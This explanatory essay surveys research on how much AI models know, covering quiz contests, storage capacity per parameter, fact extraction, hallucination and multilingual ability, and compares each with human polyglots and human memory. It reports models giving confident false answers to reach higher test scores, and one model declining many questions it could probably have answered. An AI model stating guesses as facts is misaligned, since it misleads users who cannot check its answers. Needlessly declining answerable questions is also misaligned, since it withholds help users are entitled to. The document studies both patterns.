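No one has given these exams to the best human generalists, so the nearest substitute is a contest between models and people who study general knowledge to compete. In quiz bowl, a competition popular at American schools and universities, a moderator reads a paragraph of clues about one answer. The clues go from obscure to easy, and any player can interrupt as soon as they recognise the answer, but they lose points if they are wrong. The scoring is somewhat like AA-Omniscience's net score, because good players need both wide knowledge and an accurate sense of how sure they are.

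Jordan Boyd-Graber's group at the University of Maryland developed QANTA, a quiz bowl system, and helped to organise matches between machines and people. In 2017 a system from the Japanese company Studio Ousia beat six leading quiz players by a wide margin. In 2019 a machine lost to its human opponents by 190 points to 160, but later systems reversed that result. The 2019 margin was three questions at the usual ten points for a correct answer, so one match is weak evidence of who knew more. Reaction time also makes the results harder to interpret, as Wilks noted of Watson's win on *Jeopardy!*.

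EfficientQA, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, did not centre on racing to the buzzer. Its questions came from real Google searches, and teams of trivia experts played against the computers. The organisers limited the storage most of the systems could use, to 500 megabytes in one category, to see whether it was better to use the space for a stored collection of text or for a model's weights. Many entrants searched stored text, so the contest is a poor guide to how today's much larger models would do in a closed-book match.

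Maharshi Gor and colleagues at Maryland asked a more useful question in *Do Great Minds Think Alike?* (2024): which questions favour people, and which favour machines? They analysed more than 300,000 answers to quiz questions from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. Their method, CAIMIRA, extends item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a candidate's skill and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. In the simplest version, a candidate with skill s answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

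1 / (1 + e^−(s − d)).

A player whose skill equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a player whose skill is one unit higher has a 73% chance. CAIMIRA gives each player several skills instead of one, so two players with the same total score can have very different profiles. It also estimates from each question's text how much each skill matters for answering it.

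People did better on questions that described something indirectly, which required combining background knowledge with a guess about what would explain all the clues. For example, a question might describe the events of a novel without naming a character or a place. Models such as GPT-4 did better when the question made clear exactly what information to supply. AA-Omniscience consists almost entirely of questions of this second kind because its designers deliberately remove ambiguity, so it tests models where they have long been strong relative to people.

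The human advantage on indirect clues may not have lasted. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the HLE-Diamond scores suggest that current models reason much better. But solving a hard scientific problem is different from recognizing a novel from an indirect description, so those scores do not establish whether the advantage remains.

Quiz matches tend to pit a machine against a team of specialists in different fields, such as science and literature. Beating such a team is stronger evidence of breadth than beating its best member, and a machine that narrowly loses to the team might still beat each member individually.

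### What a short answer shows

Short-answer tests are popular because they are easy to mark and hard to pass by guessing. On a test of 3,000 questions, a score of 79% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. If those questions are spread evenly over 42 topics, each topic has only about 71, and the margin for a single topic rises to more than nine points. Breadth, meaning the number of fields in which a model reaches a pass mark, is therefore harder to measure than average accuracy. Artificial Analysis' chart of the six domains does not help much, because it colours each score relative to other models rather than to a fixed standard.

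The questions are also a selective sample of each field, because each fact must have one short answer and appear in a published source. This excludes disputes among experts, practical skill, and most explanations of why something is true. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions are in English and that many sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results are weak evidence of knowledge in other languages. Each fact appears in only one form, so a model that answers correctly might not be able to answer the same question in reverse.

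One example in the grading instructions is a question about *Loveless v. Diehl*, which the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. The question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue, and the answer is Faulkner County. A lawyer who understands the ruling perfectly could still forget the county. Knowing it is decent evidence that a person has studied the case, because few people would learn it any other way. But a model may have absorbed the detail from a single sentence, and could answer correctly while misunderstanding the ruling.

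This is a reason to treat high scores with care, but facts of this kind have practical value because they help a model know what to search for. Someone who asks a model about "MCP" in a software project probably means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other programs. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that does not know this and searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

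Jackson and colleagues also compared AA-Omniscience with their company's broader index of model ability, and the two rankings differed considerably. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B had one of the better net scores despite trailing newer models on general tasks. MiniMax M2 did well on the general index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, because it so often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Evidently, one model can recall facts more reliably than another yet be worse at completing tasks.

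## How much a model knows and where its knowledge runs out

Exams only sample a model's knowledge, but researchers have also tried to estimate how much a model knows in total. They have measured how much knowledge a network of a given size can store, and prompted models to write down what they know, collecting millions of facts.

### Bits per parameter

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fact takes more bits the more alternatives it rules out. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented facts to measure how many bits a model stores. They made up as many as 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. With 67,200 possible birth dates, one date takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. A full biography takes about 48 bits, plus a few for the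 name.

Researchers trained language models from scratch on biographies of invented people, measured how accurately each model had learned the details, and calculated the fewest bits that could account for that accuracy. Models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 million parameters can hold the details of nearly four million of these people. The figure covers facts a model can use to answer a question, such as when someone was born, but not the wording of the sentences.

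Models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the capacity fell to 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a label such as a website's name in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two. Web text is more like the junk mixture than the clean biographies, so 2 bits is probably closer to a ceiling than to what a commercial model achieves. Allen-Zhu and Li also infer that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. This inference rests on their untested belief that those 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

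A later experiment gave a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, but for a different quantity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits and every string 704. The team kept adding strings until the total that a model had memorised stopped growing.

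Morris and colleagues measured raw storage, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model can produce on request. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full and then relied more on general patterns. Their capacity measurements used models with at most 20 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The measured capacity per parameter also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method to random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

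### A trillion parameters and one human memory

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. That is about 2,000 times as much as a person's long-term memory, which the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 at about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains how Landauer arrived at his number. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the experiments also tested people who had not seen the material, to allow for lucky guesses. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits. Merkle considers the estimate accurate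 only to within a factor of about ten.

The two figures are only roughly comparable, because one describes what a network could hold and the other what people retain. Landauer made this distinction in the title of a 1988 reply to critics, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The brain may well have the larger capacity. Merkle cites estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between brain cells. At 2 bits each, they could hold 10 to 1,000 times as much as the trillion-parameter model. Merkle distrusts such capacity estimates because nobody knows how many synapses contribute to memory, and the brain is highly redundant.

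Landauer's total also leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle, but counts vague memories that were just good enough to pick the right option on a test. Still, the gap in remembered material is so wide that large errors would not close it. If real models stored facts at a tenth of the assumed density and Landauer's figure were ten times too low, the trillion-parameter model would still hold 20 times as much as a person.

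### Facts need parameters, but skill needs fewer each year

Most leading developers do not publish their models' parameter counts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer them from how many obscure facts a model can state. Li wrote 1,400 questions and sorted them into seven tiers of difficulty using six "landmark" models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. The last tier holds questions that none of the six models answered correctly. Many of the harder questions ask when a museum or town was founded, or what a little-known computer scientist works on.

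After removing ambiguous questions, Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose linearly with the logarithm of size, by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and size accounted for 91% of the variation. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number predicted knowledge better than the number in use. For Beam, this suggests that the relevant figure is its total of 501.3 billion parameters, not the 23.4 billion it uses for each token.

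Li then tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size and found that they barely do. At fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning matters more, but only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. This is probably because one general method can solve many problems, so better training can fit more skill into the same network. But a model has to store a fact like the founding year of a small museum separately, because it can't be worked out from anything else.

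The idea has held up better than the size estimates. The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had nearly 10 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revised paper gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. But the flat trend over time held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, including dropping the open-weight landmark models.

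Even the strongest models that Li tested correctly answered only 22% to 28% of the questions in the last tier, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Letting a model reason before answering raised scores by about 2 points on average across all tiers, but did not raise them on the last tier. So extra thinking seems to help mainly with recalling facts that a model has already stored.

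### Getting a model to write down what it knows

GPTKB, a project based at TU Dresden, extracts a model's facts without a list of questions. A program asks the model for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, as triples such as "Vannevar Bush – born in – Everett, Massachusetts". It then asks about Everett and every other new name that comes up. The first full run, on GPT-4o-mini, took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million people, places and things, according to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025). It stopped at the researchers' limit of ten steps from Bush, before the model had run out of facts. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extracted about 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. A later edition that sorts out duplicates and namesakes as it goes, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million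 subjects.

The first GPTKB paper, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), describes such totals as lower bounds on a model's knowledge, because better prompts might extract more. They are certainly lower bounds on what a model will assert, but some of the triples are false, so a count of triples does not give a minimum number of true facts. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool for building collections of this kind, deliberately includes false beliefs so that people can inspect them.

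*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) applied the same method to whole encyclopedia articles and checked a sample of them. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles from its weights alone, and Llama-3.3-70B and a version of DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller runs on particular topics brought the total to 1.3 million. All three models are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate an encyclopedia by Claude Fable 5.2 would be.

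Another model checked each article by splitting it into at most ten separate claims and comparing each claim with the Wikipedia page on the same subject. For a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and had too little evidence to judge 30.5%. These percentages cover only the 57% of subjects that have a Wikipedia page. A human annotator who reviewed 129 verdicts agreed with about nine in ten of those marked "supported" or "insufficient evidence".

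A second paper on the project, Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, breaks GPT-5-mini's results down by how many links separate an article from the one on Bush:

| Links from Bush | Subjects on Wikipedia | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model's main failure is "silence, not error", since contradicted claims stay rare while undecided ones multiply. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Wikipedia can contradict a claim only if it covers the point, and an invented detail about an obscure college will usually be counted as undecided. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the undecided claims could be either rare knowledge or plausible invention. The share of true claims in the random sample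 could therefore be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

One article shows how much the results depend on the reference source. Of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four and left six undecided, but a wider collection of reference sites supported five of those six. The model did less well on subjects with no Wikipedia page. The wider collection supported 57.6% of the claims about those subjects for which it had usable evidence.

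All three models started from Bush, but only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias. This figure reflects which subjects each model mentioned, and a model may have plenty of knowledge about a subject it never mentioned.

### Rare and local facts

The long tail, the very large number of facts that few texts mention, includes some facts about famous subjects. Li found that for well-known places and institutions, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge, but only a few say when it opened. Models are unusually accurate on the founding years of academic journals, perhaps because bibliographies often repeat journal names and dates. They are least accurate on the founding years of towns, which may appear only in the history section of one web page.

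The same pattern applies to people. Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists, and even those with more than 10,000 citations were familiar to only 59% of the models on average. Tri Dao has about 3,000 citations in Li's database but was familiar to all 140 models, probably because he created FlashAttention, widely used software that many web pages mention along with his name.

Models do worst on local knowledge. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open-weight models on 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, asking each model about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right and unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the tenth of facts about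 the most popular subjects, every model's unknown share was at least 58%. The largest of the five has about 120 billion parameters, so the leading closed models would presumably do better, but Aijaz and colleagues did not test them. Their grading missed some correct answers, which makes the unknown shares slightly too high.

Aijaz and colleagues found that models from different families overlap more in the facts they don't know than in the facts they do. They measured the overlap between two models' sets of known or unknown facts as the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones.

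Chance alone would produce much of this contrast. If two models each fail to know 85% of the facts, independently of each other, both will miss 72% of the facts and at least one will miss 98%, so their unknown sets overlap by 0.74. Their known sets overlap by only 0.08. Aijaz and colleagues compared their own models with chance and found that the known sets overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as chance would predict, and the unknown sets only 1.1 to 1.6 times. Relative to chance, then, models share their knowledge more than their ignorance. In absolute terms they share their ignorance more, as the title says, so asking a second model of this kind will rarely fill a gap left by the first.

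This limits the claim that models have superhuman breadth. A model can know about more fields than any person and still know less about a particular town than many of its residents do. Nobody has asked people from the region these Arabic questions, so the size of any gap is unknown.

### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact may give a wrong answer instead of saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

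Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where V is the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and δ a measure of poor calibration that is usually small after this stage. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny too. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore produce many wrong ones.

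How often a model gets facts wrong depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen exactly once is a standard estimate of the share not seen at all. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

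A model can still avoid false answers by declining to answer. Developers use later stages of training to make models more careful, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model should always guess to maximize its score. Random guesses at 1,000 birthdays would earn about three points. If a wrong answer loses a point, as in the net score on AA-Omniscience, a guess earns 2p − 1 points on average, and the model should answer only when p is above 50%.

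Developers can quickly change how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining. On the obscure questions in Li's set that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to get right, it gave a false answer 98% of the time. For the smaller versions of GPT-5, released a few months later, the rate was 3% to 4%. The amount of knowledge a model stores changes far more slowly, so a lower hallucination rate does not by itself mean that a model knows more.

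A model's score can also understate its knowledge if the model declines questions it could have answered. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% on Li's questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Li suspects that Sonnet 4 could have correctly answered many of the questions it declined, though the scores cannot prove it.

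### Whether unmarked errors spoil the store

About one in eight of Claude Fable 5.2's definite answers on AA-Omniscience were false. If nothing marks a model's false answers as false, the rest may not count as knowledge, because a person ordinarily knows something only if it is true and they are not right merely by luck. *GPTKB Studio* acknowledges that researchers have not settled on a definition of knowledge for language models.

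Many of a model's facts meet that standard. If a model gives the same correct founding year in at least six of eight attempts, luck is a poor explanation. A birthday it guesses correctly by chance does not meet the standard, but an exam would still mark it correct. Accuracy scores therefore slightly overstate what a model knows, and asking each question several times would give better evidence of breadth.

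A reader who cannot check a model's answers has only its overall record to go on, but the model's internal activity contains some signs of its errors. Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models just before the models answered. Given one known fact and one unknown fact, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 95% of the time. Neither the length of the question nor the popularity of the subject explained the result.

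Such a signal could greatly reduce false answers. In a simulation with one small model, Aijaz and colleagues let the model answer an Arabic question only if a trial answer had been correct. False answers fell from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, while correct answers fell from 8.5% to 6.9%. A real system would do less well because it could not check the trial answer against an answer key. In the simulation, the model kept most of its correct answers, which suggests that most of what it knew was stable enough to separate from its guesses.

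The information a language model stores is better described as a large body of knowledge mixed with guesses than as something that only resembles knowledge. A model that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong gives users much better reason to believe the facts it does state, even though declining does not add to its knowledge.

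## How many languages models and people can use

Counts of languages are hard to compare because people set very different standards for knowing one. The translator Ioannis Ikonomou thinks a person should be comfortable reading a newspaper, follow a soap opera and the news, understand native speakers and hold a conversation (New Statesman, 2015). Ken Hale, a linguist at MIT, was much stricter. Others credited him with about 50 languages, and colleagues told of him studying a Finnish grammar on a plane and speaking the language easily on arrival. Hale himself claimed to speak only three: English, Spanish and Warlpiri, an Australian Aboriginal language. He said he could merely "talk" in the others, according to The Week's *How many languages is it possible to know?*, because he thought speaking a language included knowing all its cultural implications. The Dish's *How Many Languages Can One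 Person Learn?* draws the same contrast, between "saying things" and really understanding a language.

Hale's distinction is a version of the distinction between recall and competence, and it reduces his total from 50 languages to 3. The Hungarian polyglot Lomb Kató similarly divided her 16 languages by how well she knew them. Five "lived inside" her, five more needed at least half a day of review, and she could do translation work in the other six. Her total could fairly be counted as 5, 10 or 16, depending on the level of ability required. Any comparison between people and models therefore has to use the same level for both.

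### The human record

A hyperpolyglot is a person who knows an exceptional number of languages, but writers disagree about the minimum. Michael Erard's *How Extreme Multilingualism Reveals the Limits of Measuring Language Ability* uses the linguist Richard Hudson's threshold of six, while Lagerfeld's *A Genius for Languages* uses eleven.

The most famous hyperpolyglot is Giuseppe Mezzofanti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1849. Charles William Russell, an Irish priest who had met him, concluded in an 1858 biography that he spoke 72 languages to varying degrees. Thomas Watts suspected that Russell was flattering Mezzofanti and put the number at 60 or 61. Russell later accepted that figure, provided that it left out languages in which Mezzofanti knew only basic grammar and some vocabulary. Russell estimated that Mezzofanti had mastered 30 of the 72. Another breakdown, which The Week attributes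 to one of Mezzofanti's biographers, covers 64 languages. It also lists 30 as mastered, along with nine that he spoke imperfectly but with a perfect accent, 11 in which he could converse, and 14 that he had studied but never used.

Witnesses heard far fewer languages on any one occasion. Russell once heard Mezzofanti converse fluently in seven languages in one day. Two years later, he watched students from many countries crowd around the cardinal and talk to him in their own languages. Russell counted at least 10 or 12 speakers but would not swear that each spoke a different language. At the same gathering, students recited poems in 42 languages, but this is weaker evidence of Mezzofanti's ability because he had apparently seen many of the poems beforehand. Erard found many of them in Mezzofanti's handwriting in a Bologna archive. Pope Gregory XVI is also said to have tested him with a crowd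 of international students, and in the accounts Lagerfeld retells, Mezzofanti switched between dozens of dialects.

Russell preferred first-hand reports from native speakers to anecdotes, and he collected many such reports. But they describe separate conversations over several decades, so the total may be higher than the number of languages Mezzofanti could use in any one week. If Mezzofanti was like Lomb, he would have needed to review some of his languages before using them.

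A claim to speak many languages can fail badly when someone checks it. Ziad Fazah, a Lebanese man born in Liberia, said that he spoke 59 languages, and the *Guinness Book of World Records* listed him with 58 until its 1998 edition. In 1997 he appeared on the Chilean television programme *Viva el lunes*, where guests spoke to him in Egyptian Arabic, Finnish, Russian, Chinese, Persian, Hindi and Greek. He coped properly only with Arabic, his native language. When a guest asked him in Russian what day of the week it was, he just repeated one word of the question. Fazah said years later that the producers had not warned him of a test, so he had no time to prepare. Lomb's half-days of review make this explanation more plausible, but a speaker of Russian should not need to prepare for a question about the day of the week.

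Two people did much better in formal tests. Johan Vandewalle, a Belgian linguist, won the Polyglot of Flanders contest in 1987 by holding ten-minute conversations with native speakers, five minutes apart. The contest tested him in 22 languages, and he showed that he could communicate in 19. Powell Janulus, a Canadian, entered the Guinness records in 1985 for fluency in 42 languages. He had to converse for two hours with a native speaker of each, a total of 84 hours over a month. If the account is accurate, this is by far the strongest result on record, but it is hard to be confident because the same publisher accepted Fazah's claim. However, Janulus also worked as a court translator in British Columbia, where the provincial court authorised him in 28 languages, and a court has more reason than a record publisher to notice if a translator doesn't know a language.

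In 2024 Saima Malik-Moraleda and colleagues scanned the brains of 34 polyglots who reported knowing between 5 and 54 languages. The brain's language areas generally responded more strongly to languages in which the participants rated themselves more proficient, although the native language was an exception. This suggests that the ratings reflected something real, but the participants supplied the language counts themselves, so the study doesn't show that anyone could hold a conversation in 54 languages.

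People who think most seriously about how many languages they know tend to give low numbers. Alexander Arguelles has studied more than 60 languages, for nine hours a day, and can read about 20, but he declines to say how many he speaks. Graham Cansdale uses 14 professionally as a translator at the European Commission. According to The Week, hyperpolyglots usually claim no more than about 15 languages, though many have some familiarity with about 30 others.

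### A one-minute test for 1,939 languages

A fair comparison would give polyglots and models the same test in every language. Experts usually write such tests by hand, which is too slow for hundreds of languages. *One test, many tongues* (Van Rijn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that can create a vocabulary test from only a collection of text.

The program first picks rare words, which occur about ten times per million words in the Wikipedia version. It then generates false words based on which letters tend to follow which in the real ones, so that a false Italian word looks Italian. It pairs real and false words with similar letter patterns, and discards false words that might pass for misspellings. The test-taker marks each word as real or fake, so guessing would score 50%. Van Rijn and colleagues created tests for 60 languages from Wikipedia and for 1,939 from translations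 of the Bible. Each test takes about a minute, so all 1,939 would take about 32 hours.

In a survey across 34 countries, people averaged 79% on a one-minute vocabulary test in their native language, 60% in closely related languages and 55% in unrelated ones. The scores reflect more than vocabulary, since among learners of Greek, Finnish, German and Spanish they correlated at 0.49 to 0.64 with a set of longer tests that included listening, reading and writing. The longer tests correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.78, so the one-minute test did fairly well by comparison.

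The test would have to be used carefully to assess polyglots. Slovaks scored 79% in Czech, matching the average for native speakers across all the languages, because Slovak and Czech are so similar. In a follow-up experiment, Hindi speakers scored only 61% in Hindi and did better in English. With a single pass mark of 75%, the average Slovak would pass in Czech, but the average Hindi speaker would fail in Hindi. Comparing each person with native speakers of the language being tested would be better, but van Rijn and colleagues have native speakers' scores for only 34 languages, and they checked the Bible version in just eight.

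The test might also be too easy for a language model. A person who recognises a rare word has usually come across it while learning the language. A model may have trained on the Bible translations that supplied the real words, and could pick out the invented ones because they never appeared in its training text. A high score would then be evidence that the model had seen the words, but much weaker evidence that it could converse in the language.

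### What models claim and what they write

In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five language models how many languages they know. The models were among the best available in early 2026, though several companies have since released stronger ones.

Mukherjee and colleagues gave each model 20 versions of an English request to list the languages it supports. They then asked it to write a sentence in every language on each list, and used GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text, to check whether the sentence was in the right one.

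| Model | Claimed at least once | Confirmed at least once | Confirmed on all 20 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 |

The claims depended heavily on the wording of the request. Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from one language to 183, and English was the only one confirmed every time. The last column therefore measures how consistent a model's claims are, and Llama's result does not show that it can write only English.

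The models' lists of languages both overstate and understate their abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each claimed about 50 languages that the detector never confirmed. But Albanian was missing from Claude's confirmed languages, and the model still correctly translated the Albanian for "I love you". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the shortest lists but was the best of the five at staying in the requested language when writing longer texts in the least-resourced languages. GPT-5.4's supposed denial that it knew Tagalog is an unfair example of a model underrating itself, because the question was whether it could speak "Q34057", a database code for the language.

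Even a confirmed sentence is only modest evidence that Claude writes a language well, because the detector identifies which language a sentence is in, and clumsy Zulu would still be labeled Zulu. The detector can also fail to recognize genuine text. When Mukherjee and colleagues tried it on 2,010 genuine samples from 201 languages, it gave exactly the expected label for 81% and no decision for 9%, although some of the mismatches were only differences in how finely it divides dialects. So 140 may somewhat undercount the languages Claude can write in at all, and it probably greatly overcounts those it writes well.

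Mukherjee and colleagues next gave the models tasks in 203 languages, including English. The models wrote short stories of four to six sentences, held practice conversations with a language learner, translated in both directions, and wrote Python programs from descriptions in each language. For the stories and translations, the researchers told the models to say so if they could not do the task.

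The models usually attempted more than 94% of requests in these tasks, and often more than 98%, but got far fewer right. Most stories and conversations were at least in the requested language. GPT-5.4 was the best translator, averaging 45.5 into English and 35.4 out of it on a 0-to-100 scale of how closely a translation's letters and words match a reference version. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best programmer, and 85.5% of its programs worked.

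The translation scores suggest that models, like people, understand more languages than they can write, although scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of Mirandese, a small language of northern Portugal. A model that is very good at Spanish and Portuguese might be able to follow an instruction in Mirandese but not write it fluently. Programming is the easiest of these tasks to pass with partial understanding, because the answer is in Python whatever the language of the question.

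Another program had translated the instructions into the 202 other languages, and its translations were worse for languages with little text, so some failures must be due to badly translated instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues found only a modest link between the estimated quality of a translated prompt and a model's success in the least-resourced languages, so translation quality explains at most part of the gap.

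Failures without warning are a particular problem when a model writes in a language the user cannot read. Vandewalle's examiners were native speakers and would have noticed nonsense, but an English speaker who cannot read Quechua would not notice it in a letter the model wrote in that language.

### Whether the meaning survives

It is easy to check which language a sentence is in, but checking its meaning normally requires someone who reads that language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) avoids this by having a model translate an English text through four other languages in turn and back into English. A second model then compares the result with the original.

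The test used eight chains of languages and 200 texts, including academic abstracts, polite requests and slang. Each text started with 100 points and lost one for a minor error, five for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented statement. The pass mark was 80, a common threshold for translations that are fit for use.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best. It passed on 97.0% of texts in the three chains of high-resource languages, which have plenty of digital text for training, and on 94.7% in the three medium-resource chains. Its pass rate fell to 59.2% in the two low-resource chains, with 78.5% on the African chain, from Swahili through Arabic and Hausa to Amharic, and 40.0% on the South American chain, which includes Quechua and Guarani. The next best model, Gemma 4 31B, fell to 32.0% on the low-resource chains. Most of the other models tested were also open-weight, so these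 results leave out many of the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Errors build up over a chain of translations, which makes small weaknesses visible. Each chain has five translations, counting the last one back into English. If every translation independently had the same chance q of preserving the text, the pass rate would be q⁵. A pass rate of 97.0% would then imply a q of about 99.4%, and 59.2% would imply about 90%. Real errors don't accumulate this neatly, but a single translation into Hausa is probably much better than the whole chain's result suggests.

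The high- and medium-resource chains include 23 languages besides English, among them Japanese, Hungarian, Persian, Icelandic and Tamil. Gemini 3 Flash's translations passed for at least 93% of the texts in each chain, so it can translate adequately in about 24 languages. That is already more than most hyperpolyglots claim to know at any level.

A known weakness of round-trip translation is that a model might translate an idiom word for word into bad Finnish and then recover the original perfectly on the way back. Skorobogat and colleagues tested 60 sentences designed to expose this problem and found that models reproduced awkward phrasing instead of repairing it. That is reassuring, but a judge who sees only English still cannot tell whether the Finnish would sound natural to a Finn.

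#### Exams in translation

Developers more often report translated versions of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. MMMLU covers 14 languages besides English, and Global-MMLU covers 42 languages. The leading models already scored around 90% on MMMLU in late 2025, so it can no longer distinguish between the newest ones. Skorobogat and colleagues list both exams as too easy for current models.

They also argue that such exams measure knowledge more than language. Their evidence comes from INCLUDE, a similar exam with questions from local sources. Across six versions of open-weight models, INCLUDE scores correlated at 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge exam, but at −0.26 with users' ratings of the models in seven languages. Round-trip scores correlated at 0.94 with those ratings. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only six versions, from three pairs of related models.

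An analysis of individual mistakes is more convincing. When the team sorted one model's errors on INCLUDE by hand, they found that more than 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese came from missing knowledge and hardly any from misreading the question. This is a good reason not to use INCLUDE to rank models by language ability, but it also shows that the model could read exam questions in Bengali. A model that scores 90% on MMMLU in 14 languages must understand them well, though the score doesn't show whether it can write them.

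#### Grammar

Grammar is easier to test separately from knowledge. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in the form of one word, in 101 languages. An English pair might be "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

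They grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The table averages the results of the largest model they tested from each of six open-weight families, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

| Text available | Languages | Before chatbot training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
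| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

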